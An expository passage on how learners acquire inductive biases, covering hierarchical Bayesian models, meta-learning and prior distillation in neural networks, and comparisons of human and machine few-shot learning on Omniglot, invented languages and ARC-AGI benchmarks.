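- Two numbers describe the whole stack. β is the average proportion of black marbles, and α measures how mixed the individual bags are. If α is small, nearly every bag is almost all black or almost all white. If α is large, every bag has close to the average mixture.
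- A fixed prior gives the probabilities of the possible values of α and β.

Given α and β, the proportion of black marbles in a bag has a Beta(αβ, α(1 − β)) distribution. After h black marbles in n draws from a bag, the probability that the next one is black is therefore

(h + αβ) / (n + α).

If β is 1/2, this is Carnap's rule with α in place of his λ. Someone has to choose λ for Carnap's learner, but this learner estimates α from the bags it has already opened.

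Suppose that β is 1/2 and α is either 0.02 or 10, with equal probability. The probability of drawing five black marbles in a row from one bag is 0.49 if α is 0.02 and 0.063 if α is 10. Each bag that yields five marbles of one colour therefore multiplies the odds that α is 0.02 by 7.8. A bag that yields three of one colour and two of the other multiplies the odds that α is 10 by 64. The learner then draws one black marble from a new bag and predicts the colour of the next.

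| Earlier bags, with five draws from each | Probability that α is 0.02 | Probability that the next marble is black |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| One bag, all one colour | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Two bags, each all one colour | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Four bags, each all one colour | 0.9997 | 0.99 |
| One bag, three marbles against two | 0.02 | 0.55 |

After seeing four bags that each contain marbles of a single colour, the learner needs only one marble from a new bag to be almost certain of the colour of the rest. If α and β were fixed, its predictions about the new bag would not depend on the earlier bags, because it would treat each bag as a separate problem.

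Kemp and colleagues compared their model with a 1983 experiment by Richard Nisbett and others. Participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe were brown-skinned but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Kemp and colleagues gave the model invented data on 20 other tribes, with 20 members from each. Everyone in a tribe had the same skin colour, while obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40%. Given one member of a new tribe, the model generalised strongly from that person's skin colour but weakly from their weight, as people had. Hume's contrast between loaves and eggs may have a similar explanation. The comparison shows that suitable experience could produce such expectations, but it does not show that people had that experience.

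### The shape bias in children

Children who learn a new noun for an object tend to extend it to other objects of the same shape, even if the colour and texture differ. Psychologists call this the shape bias. In the hierarchical model, each noun corresponds to a bag and the objects it names to the marbles, and each feature has its own α.

A child would need only a few nouns to learn this. Suppose there are ten equally common shapes and ten equally common colours, and that α is again either 0.02 or 10 for each feature. The child hears four nouns, each applied to two objects that match in shape but not in colour. A match in shape is 5.4 times as probable under the small α as under the large one, so four matches give odds of about 850 to 1 that objects with the same name share a shape. The mismatches in colour are even stronger evidence that objects with the same name vary in colour. When the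 child then hears one object called a "dax", the model gives a probability of 0.98 that the next dax will have the same shape and 0.18 that it will have the same colour.

Kemp and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which Linda Smith and colleagues trained children in the laboratory, which led them to show a shape bias earlier than it normally emerges. This is strong evidence that experience can produce the bias, but weaker evidence that untrained children acquire it in the same way, and it does not show what computation they perform. Larissa Samuelson, and later Eliana Colunga and Smith, built neural networks that also acquire a shape bias. Kemp and colleagues object that it is hard to tell which abstract knowledge makes such a network succeed, whereas their own model represents each level of knowledge separately. But they offer their model as an account of what the data justify, not of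 the mechanism.

Shape is a poor guide to some nouns. Cups tend to share a shape, but a puddle and a drop are both called "milk" because of their material. Kemp and colleagues therefore extended the model to sort nouns into kinds, which correspond loosely to objects and substances, and to learn separate values of α and β for each kind.

### The prior above the prior

Learning a prior in this way requires another prior one level up. The learner with the marbles began with equal probabilities for two values of α. If it had given the small value a probability of zero, it could not have learned that bags tend to be uniform, however many uniform bags it saw. Kemp and colleagues accept that some overhypotheses must be innate. They propose adding levels to a model until the knowledge at the top is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate.

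This is a gain if the choice at the top level matters less than the choice it replaces, as it does in the marbles example. If the learner starts with odds of 100 to 1 against the small α, four uniform bags shift the odds to 37 to 1 in favour. The learner then gives the next marble a 0.98 probability of being black, compared with 0.99 when it started with even odds. Kemp and colleagues likewise found that changing the top level of their model had little effect on the pattern of its predictions.

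Goodman's riddle about "grue" still applies, however. Another overhypothesis is that bags opened before 2040 are uniform and bags opened later are mixed. The bags opened so far are no evidence against it, so only the prior at the top level can favour the ordinary overhypothesis.

The debate over innate knowledge is therefore about how specific the top level is. Noam Chomsky's account of language fits the same scheme. The structures of particular sentences are at the bottom, the grammar of a language is above them, and a universal grammar at the top restricts which grammars a child considers. A hierarchical model can include a universal grammar or replace it with something less specific.

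Such models weaken one argument for innateness, that children cannot have learned abstract knowledge if they have it before concrete knowledge. Some researchers have reported that infants form broad categories such as "animal" before narrower ones such as "rabbit". A hierarchical model can learn faster at the abstract level because evidence from every task bears on it. Two matching marbles from one bag multiply the odds in favour of the small α by only 1.8, but two from each of ten bags multiply them by about 390. Because of the regress, however, showing that children learn a bias doesn't show that they started without one.

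Innate knowledge may also come from data other than the individual's own. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, suggests viewing evolution as equivalent to training on a larger dataset before birth. On this view, machine learning often solves a problem in one step that humans solve in two, through evolution and then individual learning.

### How many tasks a learner needs

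*Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020) gives bounds on how much experience a learner needs to acquire a bias. The learner receives tasks drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which Baxter calls the environment. The learner starts with a family of hypothesis spaces, receives m examples of each of n tasks, and selects the space whose best hypotheses have the lowest average error on those examples.

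The clearest case is a network that computes k features of its input using W weights that all the tasks share. Each task then combines the features using k weights of its own. For a given accuracy and level of confidence, the number of examples that suffices for each task grows in proportion to

k + W/n.

Multiplying k + W/n by the number of tasks, n, gives nk + W examples in total. The W shared weights add to this total only once, while each task adds k. With 10 features and 10,000 shared weights, k + W/n is 10,010 for one task, 110 for 100 tasks and 11 for 10,000 tasks. Once the learner has good features, the number of examples it needs for a new task is proportional to k.

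Good performance on new tasks also requires learning from enough different tasks, because a few may not represent the environment. Baxter's bound is useful for showing that the required number of tasks grows in proportion to W, but its constants are far too large to estimate how many tasks a child or a program needs. For an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the general theorem requires at least 146,000 tasks even if the family contains only one hypothesis space and the learner therefore has no bias to choose.

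A second, Bayesian version gives an exact result for long sequences of examples. A learner that doesn't know the environment's prior accumulates prediction losses on each task that grow as

(k + W/n) × (log m)/2,

whereas one that knows it accumulates losses that grow as k × (log m)/2. The cost of not knowing the prior therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks increases. This version assumes that the true prior is among those the learner considers.

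Both versions guarantee good performance only on average, so a learner may still do very badly on some tasks from the same environment. Neither version refutes Hume, because the learner still relies on an assumption about its environment. Baxter points out that a learner that looks for a small set of useful features will acquire a poor bias if the environment has no such set. Baxter calls the choice of family a "hyper-bias" and argues that it can be much weaker than the bias it replaces. Assuming that some small set of features exists is much easier than knowing what the features are.

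### Meta-learning in neural networks

Meta-learning is the counterpart of this process in networks. A network trains on many tasks so that it can learn new tasks of the same kind from fewer examples. One common method is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. It searches for good starting weights by repeating four steps:

1. Choose a task, and copy the current starting weights into a temporary network.
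2. Train the temporary network on a few examples of the task by ordinary gradient descent.
3. Measure its error on other examples of the same task.
4. Adjust the starting weights in the direction that would have reduced that error after training.

The fourth step is a search for weights that perform the tasks well after a little training, even if they don't perform them well before it.

In a network with one weight, the starting weight that MAML learns can act like the mean of a Bayesian prior. Suppose each task is to estimate an unknown number from a noisy measurement. The numbers have a mean of 10 and a variance of 1 across tasks, and the measurement noise also has a variance of 1. The network takes one training step, which moves its weight halfway to the measurement. Under these conditions, MAML learns a starting weight of 10, so a new measurement of 12 leads the network to estimate 11.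 A Bayesian learner whose prior has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1 gives the same estimate.

Erin Grant and colleagues showed in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) that MAML can be understood as estimating the parameters of a prior in a hierarchical Bayesian model. The starting weights represent the centre of the prior, and limited training keeps the network near them. Grant's thesis, *Cognitive analyses of machine learning systems* (2022), used this connection to extend MAML to sample from a posterior. After training on sine waves of various heights and phases, the model received a few points from a new wave. All the sampled curves were sinusoidal, and they varied more when the points were less informative, as expected of a learner with a prior over sine waves.

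The match depends on when training stops. In the one-weight example, the estimate after five steps would be 11.94, and further training would bring it closer to the measurement, 12. The Bayesian answer is 11 however long the computation takes.

Researchers know less about how the starting weights of a large network store what it has learned from earlier tasks. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that most of the network may hold reusable components, while weights near the output select and recombine them for each task. This resembles Baxter's division between shared features and weights for individual tasks. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) make the prior explicit in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*. They use a collection of datasets to learn a probability distribution over a network's weights, then use that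 distribution as the prior of a Bayesian neural network.

### Distilling a prior into a network

If meta-learning gives a network a prior suited to its training tasks, a researcher should be able to choose the prior by choosing the tasks. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried this with language, in work that McCoy and Griffiths had first posted as a preprint in 2023. The hybrid networks for the number game learned to copy a Bayesian model's answers, whereas here the network practised learning tasks that came from a Bayesian model's prior. The method has three steps:

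1. Define the prior. McCoy and Griffiths used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". Their probabilistic model builds rules from basic operations, such as joining, choosing, repeating, nesting and keeping two parts of a string in step. Rules that need fewer operations are more probable.
2. Draw tasks from the prior. They sampled 25,000 languages and a set of strings from each.
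3. Apply meta-learning. They used MAML to train an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and maintains a memory of it. Its task was to predict the next symbol.

They then tested the network on 56 formal languages that were not used in its meta-learning. Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi had used the same 56 languages to test a Bayesian learner that searches through possible rules. The meta-trained network needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner. A standard network with the same architecture but random starting weights needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian learner to reach the same level. The meta-trained network also took at most five minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

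The two learners had different priors, however. When McCoy and Griffiths sampled 10,000 languages from Yang and Piantadosi's prior, 94.4% contained only one string, so a network could have learned little from them. McCoy and Griffiths therefore designed a prior that produced more varied languages. The similar scores show only that both learners have biases that suit the 56 test languages.

The meta-trained network was also fast enough to learn from 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children in English, which would have been impractical for the Bayesian learner. McCoy and Griffiths measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between at each step. The meta-trained network scored 19.66 and the standard network 19.75, an improvement of less than half a percent. We would expect a small difference if the prior matters mainly when data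 are scarce. With less text, meta-training helped some sizes of network substantially and others negligibly, and it never made the results much worse.

Other tests used pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. The meta-trained network gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability slightly more often on all four sets of pairs. Much of its advantage on two sets came from sentences with repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". On one set, the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed these sentences. This fits the chosen prior, which allowed for repetition.

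McCoy and Griffiths also varied the prior to check whether the network's bias changed with it. Without the operation for repeating and nesting, the network did worse on eight test languages that require it. Without the operation for keeping parts in step, it did worse on eight languages that require both operations. In English, the networks are more likely to expect a sentence if it has just occurred, and meta-training strengthened this tendency. They had attributed this effect to the operation for keeping parts in step, but it was about as strong without that operation. They conclude that the method reliably transfers the intended bias to new formal languages, but that its effects on other kinds of data are harder to predict.

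*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same three steps to concept learning. McCoy and Griffiths present the method as a way to build a model with a chosen bias, not as a theory of how humans acquired theirs.

### Prior or head start

A good starting point can speed up learning without giving a network the intended prior. When several hypotheses fit the data, a network with that prior should favour the same ones the prior does, and about as strongly.

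Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether meta-trained networks acquire a preference for simple languages. They built 5,000 formal languages of widely varying complexity, then meta-trained some networks mostly on simple languages and others mostly on complex ones. If meta-learning transfers the distribution of tasks to the network, the networks trained mostly on complex languages should generalise worse. Both groups learned new languages much better than networks without meta-training, and neither group was clearly better than the other.

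They also meta-trained networks on a single language, changing which symbols stood for which letters from one episode to the next. Networks meta-trained on a suitable language, such as the one containing abc, aabbcc and aaabbbccc, did at least as well on other languages as networks meta-trained on 5,000 languages. This is surprising because a prior concentrated on one language should make others very hard to learn. Meta-training on a language that can be learned without counting or similar abilities gave little benefit.

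Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training gives a network useful mechanisms, in this case counters, that it can reuse in later tasks. As evidence, they report that GRUs, which are similar to LSTMs but cannot count in the same way, gained nothing from the same meta-training. They did not look inside the networks for counters, so the mechanism remains an inference. Their "complex" training sets also favoured only medium complexity, because the languages had an upper limit.

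These results are strong evidence against the claim that the network acquired a prior for simplicity. They are compatible with McCoy and Griffiths's experiments on removing operations, because a network that is never trained on nesting may not develop the mechanism for it. A ready-made counter is also an inductive bias in the broad sense, because it favours some generalisations over others, but it differs from the probability distribution that the researchers intended to transfer.

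*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish et al., 2026) raises a more general objection, that a prior should be part of what the learner optimises, alongside fit to the data. MAML changes only the starting weights, and the network then minimises its prediction error in the usual way. This objection is not decisive on its own, because a linear model trained from random Gaussian weights also minimises only its error, yet its final weights can have exactly the distribution that Bayes' rule gives.

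Their experiments are more damaging. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on small samples of each test language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data, whereas Well and colleagues continued for 55. The network's error on the training strings kept falling while its error on new strings rose, most clearly for languages in which few test strings had appeared in training. As in the one-weight example, more steps move the network away from its favourable starting point and towards whatever fits the sample best. One could count the stopping rule as part of the learner, so that hypotheses near the starting weights have a higher prior. Well and colleagues reply that Grant's result holds only under conditions this network does not meet, such as linear regression with a Gaussian prior, and that nothing ensures the resulting prior matches the intended one.

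They also criticise the score used to compare the network with the Bayesian learner, because it considers only the 25 most probable strings. In one test language, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network had a perfect score after 1,000 examples, but when Well and colleagues gave it longer strings, the longest string it ended in the right place had 38 a's. After 100,000 examples, the longest had 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, so it would be right for any length.

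Strings with more than 38 a's have a probability of about two in ten million in this language, so these failures hardly affect ordinary predictions. The network also generalised well beyond its data: after ten examples with at most four a's, it could correctly end a string with 51 a's. This is far more than memorisation, but the network has not converged on the rule, because its limit can fall from 51 to 38 as the data increase. Well and colleagues tested only one of the 40 published networks, though the others differ only in their random starting points. The evidence supports the claims that the network needs far fewer examples and is biased towards certain kinds of pattern, but not the claim that it reproduces the original prior.

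### Formal languages and tuned architectures

Pre-training is a simpler way to use formal languages. The network learns to predict strings from them, then moves on to another language without any practice at learning quickly. Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky found in work from 2020 and 2023 that pre-training on formal languages, or even on music, can help a network learn natural language. Goodale and colleagues cite this work and suggest that useful mechanisms may explain this benefit too.

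When McCoy and Griffiths combined their 25,000 languages into one dataset for ordinary pre-training, the network did substantially worse than with MAML. If pre-training helps a network, the network has learned something transferable. To show that it has acquired a particular prior, researchers also need to test which generalisations it favours.

Researchers can tune a network's architecture instead of its starting weights. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, replaced some of the fixed nonlinear functions in language models with adjustable curves. They tuned the curves on one dataset, discarded the models' other weights, and trained new models from scratch with the curves fixed, so only 128 numbers passed from the first stage to the second.

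On all seven datasets, models whose curves suited the data learned faster or performed better than models with standard functions. Curves tuned on ordinary English also helped with computer code and did about as well as the standard functions on mathematics. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard functions on English and code. Curves tuned on text with scrambled word order worked very poorly, so the successful curves must have captured something about the structure of text, not only word frequencies.

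This is better evidence of a lasting bias than a good set of starting weights is, because training cannot overwrite the curves. Some models also reached a better final performance, rather than only learning faster. But Teney and colleagues did not specify a prior in advance or infer one from the models' predictions, so the results show that the architecture suits certain data, but not which probabilities it gives to different hypotheses. Tuning the curves also required its own training data. The models were small, with 40 to 120 million weights, and the researchers leave open whether the benefits would persist in larger ones.

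## Comparing people and machines that learn from few examples

Someone who learns a new letter from one example has usually seen many other letters before, as has a network trained on hundreds of characters that can do the same. Whether people or machines learn from less data therefore depends on which data one counts. It also depends on what one measures, because learners with very different priors can make the same number of mistakes.

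### What a comparison must hold fixed

Researchers can easily give two learners the same examples within a task, but matching their earlier experience is much harder. Before a test, an adult has had decades of seeing, drawing and talking, and a pretrained network has processed its training data. A researcher can leave that earlier experience as it is when measuring how well a learner uses a new example, but has to count all of the learner's data when measuring its total sample efficiency.

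A learner's accuracy is a poor guide to its prior. Suppose an experimenter tests three learners with the two bags described earlier. Bag A has 80% red balls and bag B has 20%. The experimenter uses the bags equally often and draws two balls each time, returning the first before drawing the second. Each learner applies Bayes' rule to the balls it remembers and names the more probable bag.

| Learner | Errors when the bag is A | Errors when the bag is B | Score |
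|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 0.1 on A, remembers both balls | 36% | 4% | 80% |
| Prior of 0.9 on A, remembers both balls | 4% | 36% | 80% |
| Prior of 0.1 on A, remembers only the last ball | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The first learner answers A only after two red balls, which bag A produces 64% of the time and bag B 4% of the time. The second learner has the opposite prior and the same score, but makes most of its errors on bag B rather than bag A. The third has the first learner's prior but remembers only one ball, which is not enough to outweigh that prior, so it always answers B. Random errors would also lower a score without changing the prior. If the first learner guessed on one trial in five, it would score 74%.

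When Lake and colleagues tested their hybrid networks on rules about coloured shapes, the networks were right 69% of the time both before and after tuning on human answers, but tuning made them much better at predicting people's answers. A fair comparison therefore needs each learner's answer to each question, not just its overall accuracy. The learners also need similar instructions and memory aids.

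### Learning a character from one example

Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released it in 2015 to compare how people and machines learn from a single example. In the main test, a learner sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 images from the same alphabet. Random guessing gives an error rate of 95%.

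They also built a Bayesian model that represents each character as a small program for drawing it. The program assembles strokes from simpler movements and specifies how the strokes relate to one another. It includes some randomness, so running it twice gives two different drawings of the same character. The researchers built some of this structure into the model, and it learned the rest of its prior over programs from 964 characters in 30 other alphabets, including recordings of people's pen movements. As *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains, the model draws a new example of a character by searching for a program that represents the image it has seen and then running that program.

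Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed the first three years of results. People had an error rate of 4.5%, which probably understates their ability, since they answered quickly and were not rewarded for accuracy. The Bayesian model's error rate was 3.3%, and a simple neural network's was 13.5%.

Later networks often had much lower reported error rates, but mostly on an easier test in which the 20 characters come from different alphabets. A prototypical network, which is trained on many one-example problems and matches each image to the most similar example, had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier test. When Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original test, its error rate was 13.7%.

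Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, did better on the original test with a network that compares two images part by part. The next table gives error rates on that test after training on 30 alphabets and after training on five.

| Learner | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program model | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple neural network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
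| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Network by Polis and Ilin | 2.5% | 21% |
| The same network, with rotated characters added | 1.75% | 4.9% |

With 30 alphabets, this network made fewer errors than people. It made none when Polis and Ilin had it answer 20 questions together, using the fact that each question had a different answer. That perfect score can't be compared with the human score, because the original test treats each choice separately.

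The results for five alphabets show how much the networks depended on earlier data. Lake and colleagues consider five a more realistic number, since most people read and write only one or a few alphabets. With five alphabets, Polis and Ilin's network came close to the Bayesian model only after they added three rotated copies of each character as new characters. Lake and colleagues object to such additions because they quadruple the number of characters the learner has studied.

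The five-alphabet test isn't obviously fair to the networks either. People who know one alphabet have also spent years looking at objects and drawing pictures, while these networks had no other training. The Bayesian model needed few alphabets partly because its designers built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes. The test shows that this assumption can replace a good deal of data, but not that people make the same assumption or that they acquired it from less experience.

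Omniglot also includes tasks where people's answers vary, which reveal more about what a learner has inferred. In one, people and the Bayesian model each drew new examples of a character after seeing it once. Judges trying to identify the machine's drawings were right 52% of the time, where chance was 50%, and only three of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance. In 2019 Lake and colleagues found that neural networks often produced examples that varied too much or too little.

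*Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) identifies a problem with using Omniglot to compare people and machines. Omniglot's contributors were asked to copy each character as accurately as possible, so their drawings vary less than free drawings would. The paper proposes using a different collection of sketches and measuring how recognisable each drawing is and how far it departs from the example (its originality). *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) reports a model whose average position on these two measures was within 0.08 of people's, with originality on a scale from 0 to 1. This is close, but groups of drawings with the same averages can still vary in different ways.

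### Learning compositional instructions

Errors were particularly informative in a study by Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They taught people a small invented language whose words translate into rows of coloured circles. In one version, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. Other words are functions:

- "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
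- "blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "kiki" reverses the order of what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

Participants studied 14 instructions and then translated ten new ones, some of which combined functions in ways they had not seen. The study examples stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to rely on memory. The 25 people in the analysis gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

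In about a quarter of the errors, people gave every word exactly one colour, as if "fep" were the name of a colour. In 23.3% of the errors on instructions with "kiki", they left the colours in the order of the words, so that "dax kiki lug" became red, blue. Neither pattern would be likely if people had lost concentration and answered at random. The examples had shown that some words are functions and that "kiki" reverses the order, so these errors suggest prior preferences strong enough to persist despite some contrary evidence.

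To test this directly, Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to translate seven instructions without seeing any examples, so they had no data to favour one hypothesis over another. There were no right answers, but 62% gave each word one colour, 79% kept the colours in the order of the words, and 93% gave every instruction a different translation. More than half did all three. These answers reflect the prior almost directly, although they also depend on what participants thought the experimenter wanted.

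These preferences would lead a learner to make mistakes in this experiment but might help them learn a real language faster. Words in natural languages often have a single meaning each, and they often appear in the same order as the things they describe.

Lake and Baroni also trained a network by meta-learning on 100,000 small invented languages. When the network sampled its answers, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the human figure. It also made both kinds of human error, but this is weak evidence about how people acquire their biases, because Lake and Baroni had included such errors in its training answers at about the human rate. Even so, 56.3% of the network's errors gave each word one colour, a different proportion from people's. A rule-based model with the correct grammar that sometimes made the same two kinds of error predicted people's answers about as well as the network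 did. People's answers therefore show their biases but not the mechanism that produces them.

In a 2026 study, Lake and colleagues removed the hand-made errors and instead tuned a network on answers from 166 people. On instructions with "kiki", 7% of the network's errors kept the original order, compared with 23% of people's errors and none of the errors from a network without the human answers, so the tuned network had learned part of this bias from human behaviour alone.

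People show similar preferences with shapes. In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2023) showed people a few "alien figures" with a shared name, each built from one to three simple shapes, and asked which other figures had the same name. People tended to assume that rotating a figure, or attaching its parts differently, did not change what kind of figure it was. When they made new figures themselves, they often chose a part or an orientation that completed a pattern in the examples. Measuring only classification accuracy would not have revealed this tendency to complete patterns.

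### Words heard and words read

Language models have far more earlier data to draw on than people do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimated in 2023 that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three quarters of a word per token, this is about 11 trillion words, or 130,000 to 460,000 times as many as a 12-year-old has heard.

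These numbers don't measure everything that children and models learn from. Children hear words while looking at things, acting and getting replies, whereas a model's text covers far more subjects than any family discusses. Evolution may also count as earlier training for the child. The ratio still shows that ordinary language models are not evidence of what a learner could do with a child's data, so researchers study that question by training small models on limited text. McCoy and Griffiths, for example, used 8.6 million words, which is one to four years of speech at the BabyLM rates.

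Even with equal data, models and children might have different biases. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that we cannot learn much about human language from language models, because the models would learn a real language and an "impossible" one, which breaks the rules all human languages seem to follow, equally easily. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by altering 100 million words of English and training small language models on the results. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, in some they reversed part or all of it, and in some they put a verb's ending four words after the verb.

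Every altered version was harder for the models to learn than English, but what this implies depends on the alteration. Shuffling three different words at random makes the data itself harder to predict, because even a perfect learner cannot know which of the six orders will come up. This adds at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits to its loss. With reversal, each reversed sentence comes from exactly one original and has the same probability, so a perfect learner would have the same average loss per sentence on both versions. If reversed English is harder for a model to learn, the difference must come from the model's own bias or the way it was trained.

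### Soft and hard biases in language

Researchers debated the meaning of these results, among other topics, in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) replied to critics of their earlier article on what linguists can learn from language models. Both also co-authored the study by Kallini and colleagues.

They argue that a language learner does not need the kind of hard biases that some linguists have proposed, in which a child makes only a few categorical choices and these determine the rest of the grammar. Language models seem to have many soft biases, which resemble a Bayesian prior that favours some grammars without excluding the others. One example is a preference for languages in which words that help to predict each other are close together. Such a preference could be innate and could be useful for tasks other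 than language.

The linguists Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz objected that every learner has a hard bias, because there are always hypotheses it cannot represent. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but consider it trivial, because a large network's preferences among the hypotheses it can represent explain more about how it generalises than the limits on what it can represent. The experiments with random labels support this reply for large networks, but they don't show that a child's hypothesis space is equally broad.

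Other critics, Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, wrote that Kallini and colleagues had found only two impossible languages harder to learn than English, and had concluded that models need no linguistic priors. Futrell and Mahowald answer that all the tested versions were harder and that the study had attributed the difference to biases that suit language. They add that a model can be informative even if it can learn impossible languages, since people can learn them too. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. But activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language, increased with learning only for the real rules, so the similar scores may have come from different processes.

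A sharper test of bias uses examples that fit two rules equally well. One can turn "the dog will run" into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, because they are the same word. In "the dog that can bark will run" they are different words, and only moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "will the dog that can bark run?" In 2018 Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that networks trained on ambiguous examples tended to learn to move the first auxiliary. Futrell and Mahowald report that Kabir Ahuja and colleagues later used the same examples with a different training objective and got networks that followed the structure of the sentence instead. The preference for the first auxiliary therefore depended on the whole training procedure and was not a property of neural networks in general.

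These experiments make a good case that soft biases can be enough to learn much of a language, but they do not establish that soft biases are enough for a child. A learner with a weak preference needs more data to reach the right generalisation than one with a strong and correct preference, so success with trillions of words is little evidence that soft biases are enough to learn from tens of millions. Futrell and Mahowald accept that it would be informative if models could not learn some structures from a human-sized amount of data.

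### Recent tests of abstract reasoning

The best-known tests of how current AI systems learn from few examples are in the ARC-AGI series, which the researcher François Chollet started. A puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. People without special training have solved every puzzle in the set, though one person might not be able to solve them all.

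*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the competition results of 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and three other teams also passed 85%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goals. Players have to act to find out how each game works, so the number of actions they take roughly measures how much data they need within the task. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so by this measure it needed less new data within the games than most people did.

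The scores depend heavily on memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. Another setup, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard setup | With a provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort (September 2026) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
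| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard setup in December, at 81.2%. The gap between the columns is a real case of the third learner in the bag example. The model and its earlier training are the same in both columns, so a different prior cannot explain the gap. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, who can remember why they made their earlier moves, while the standard setup is more useful for comparing models with each other.

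None of these scores accounts for the data a learner saw before the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. It tries a few actions at a time, then records the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has rejected. The system learns from few examples in the ordinary sense, but it uses a language model whose 176 billion weights were trained beforehand.

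Systems with little or no pretraining do much worse. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier and easier set, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. Their 2026 program searches for short rules using built-in knowledge about grids, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. These results come from different sets of puzzles and very different amounts of computation, so they give only a rough idea of how much pretraining contributes. However, the source of each learner's biases is known.

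### Human-like priors or familiar tasks

A pretrained model may perform well from few examples for at least two reasons. It may have acquired a prior like ours. People wrote most of its training text, so a model that predicts the text well may come to favor the same kinds of rules that people do. Alternatively, its earlier data may have covered the task. A model trained on many similar puzzles would give the right rule a high prior probability, whether or not people find that rule natural.

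The two explanations can both be partly true, because a prior learned from experience depends on what that experience covered. But they make different predictions about unfamiliar tasks and mistakes. If a model has a human-like prior, new rules that are easy or hard for people should be easy or hard for the model too. If it relies on the coverage of its training data, it should do well on tasks that resemble that data and badly on others, even when people see little difference between them.

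A model cannot score highly on hidden puzzles by storing the answers, but it may have practised on the same type of puzzle. The winners of the 2025 competition trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025 Refinement Loops Drive AI Reasoning Progress* (2025) also reports that models used the correct colours for ARC puzzles without being told which to use. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on ARC data, but it does not show how much that raised their scores.

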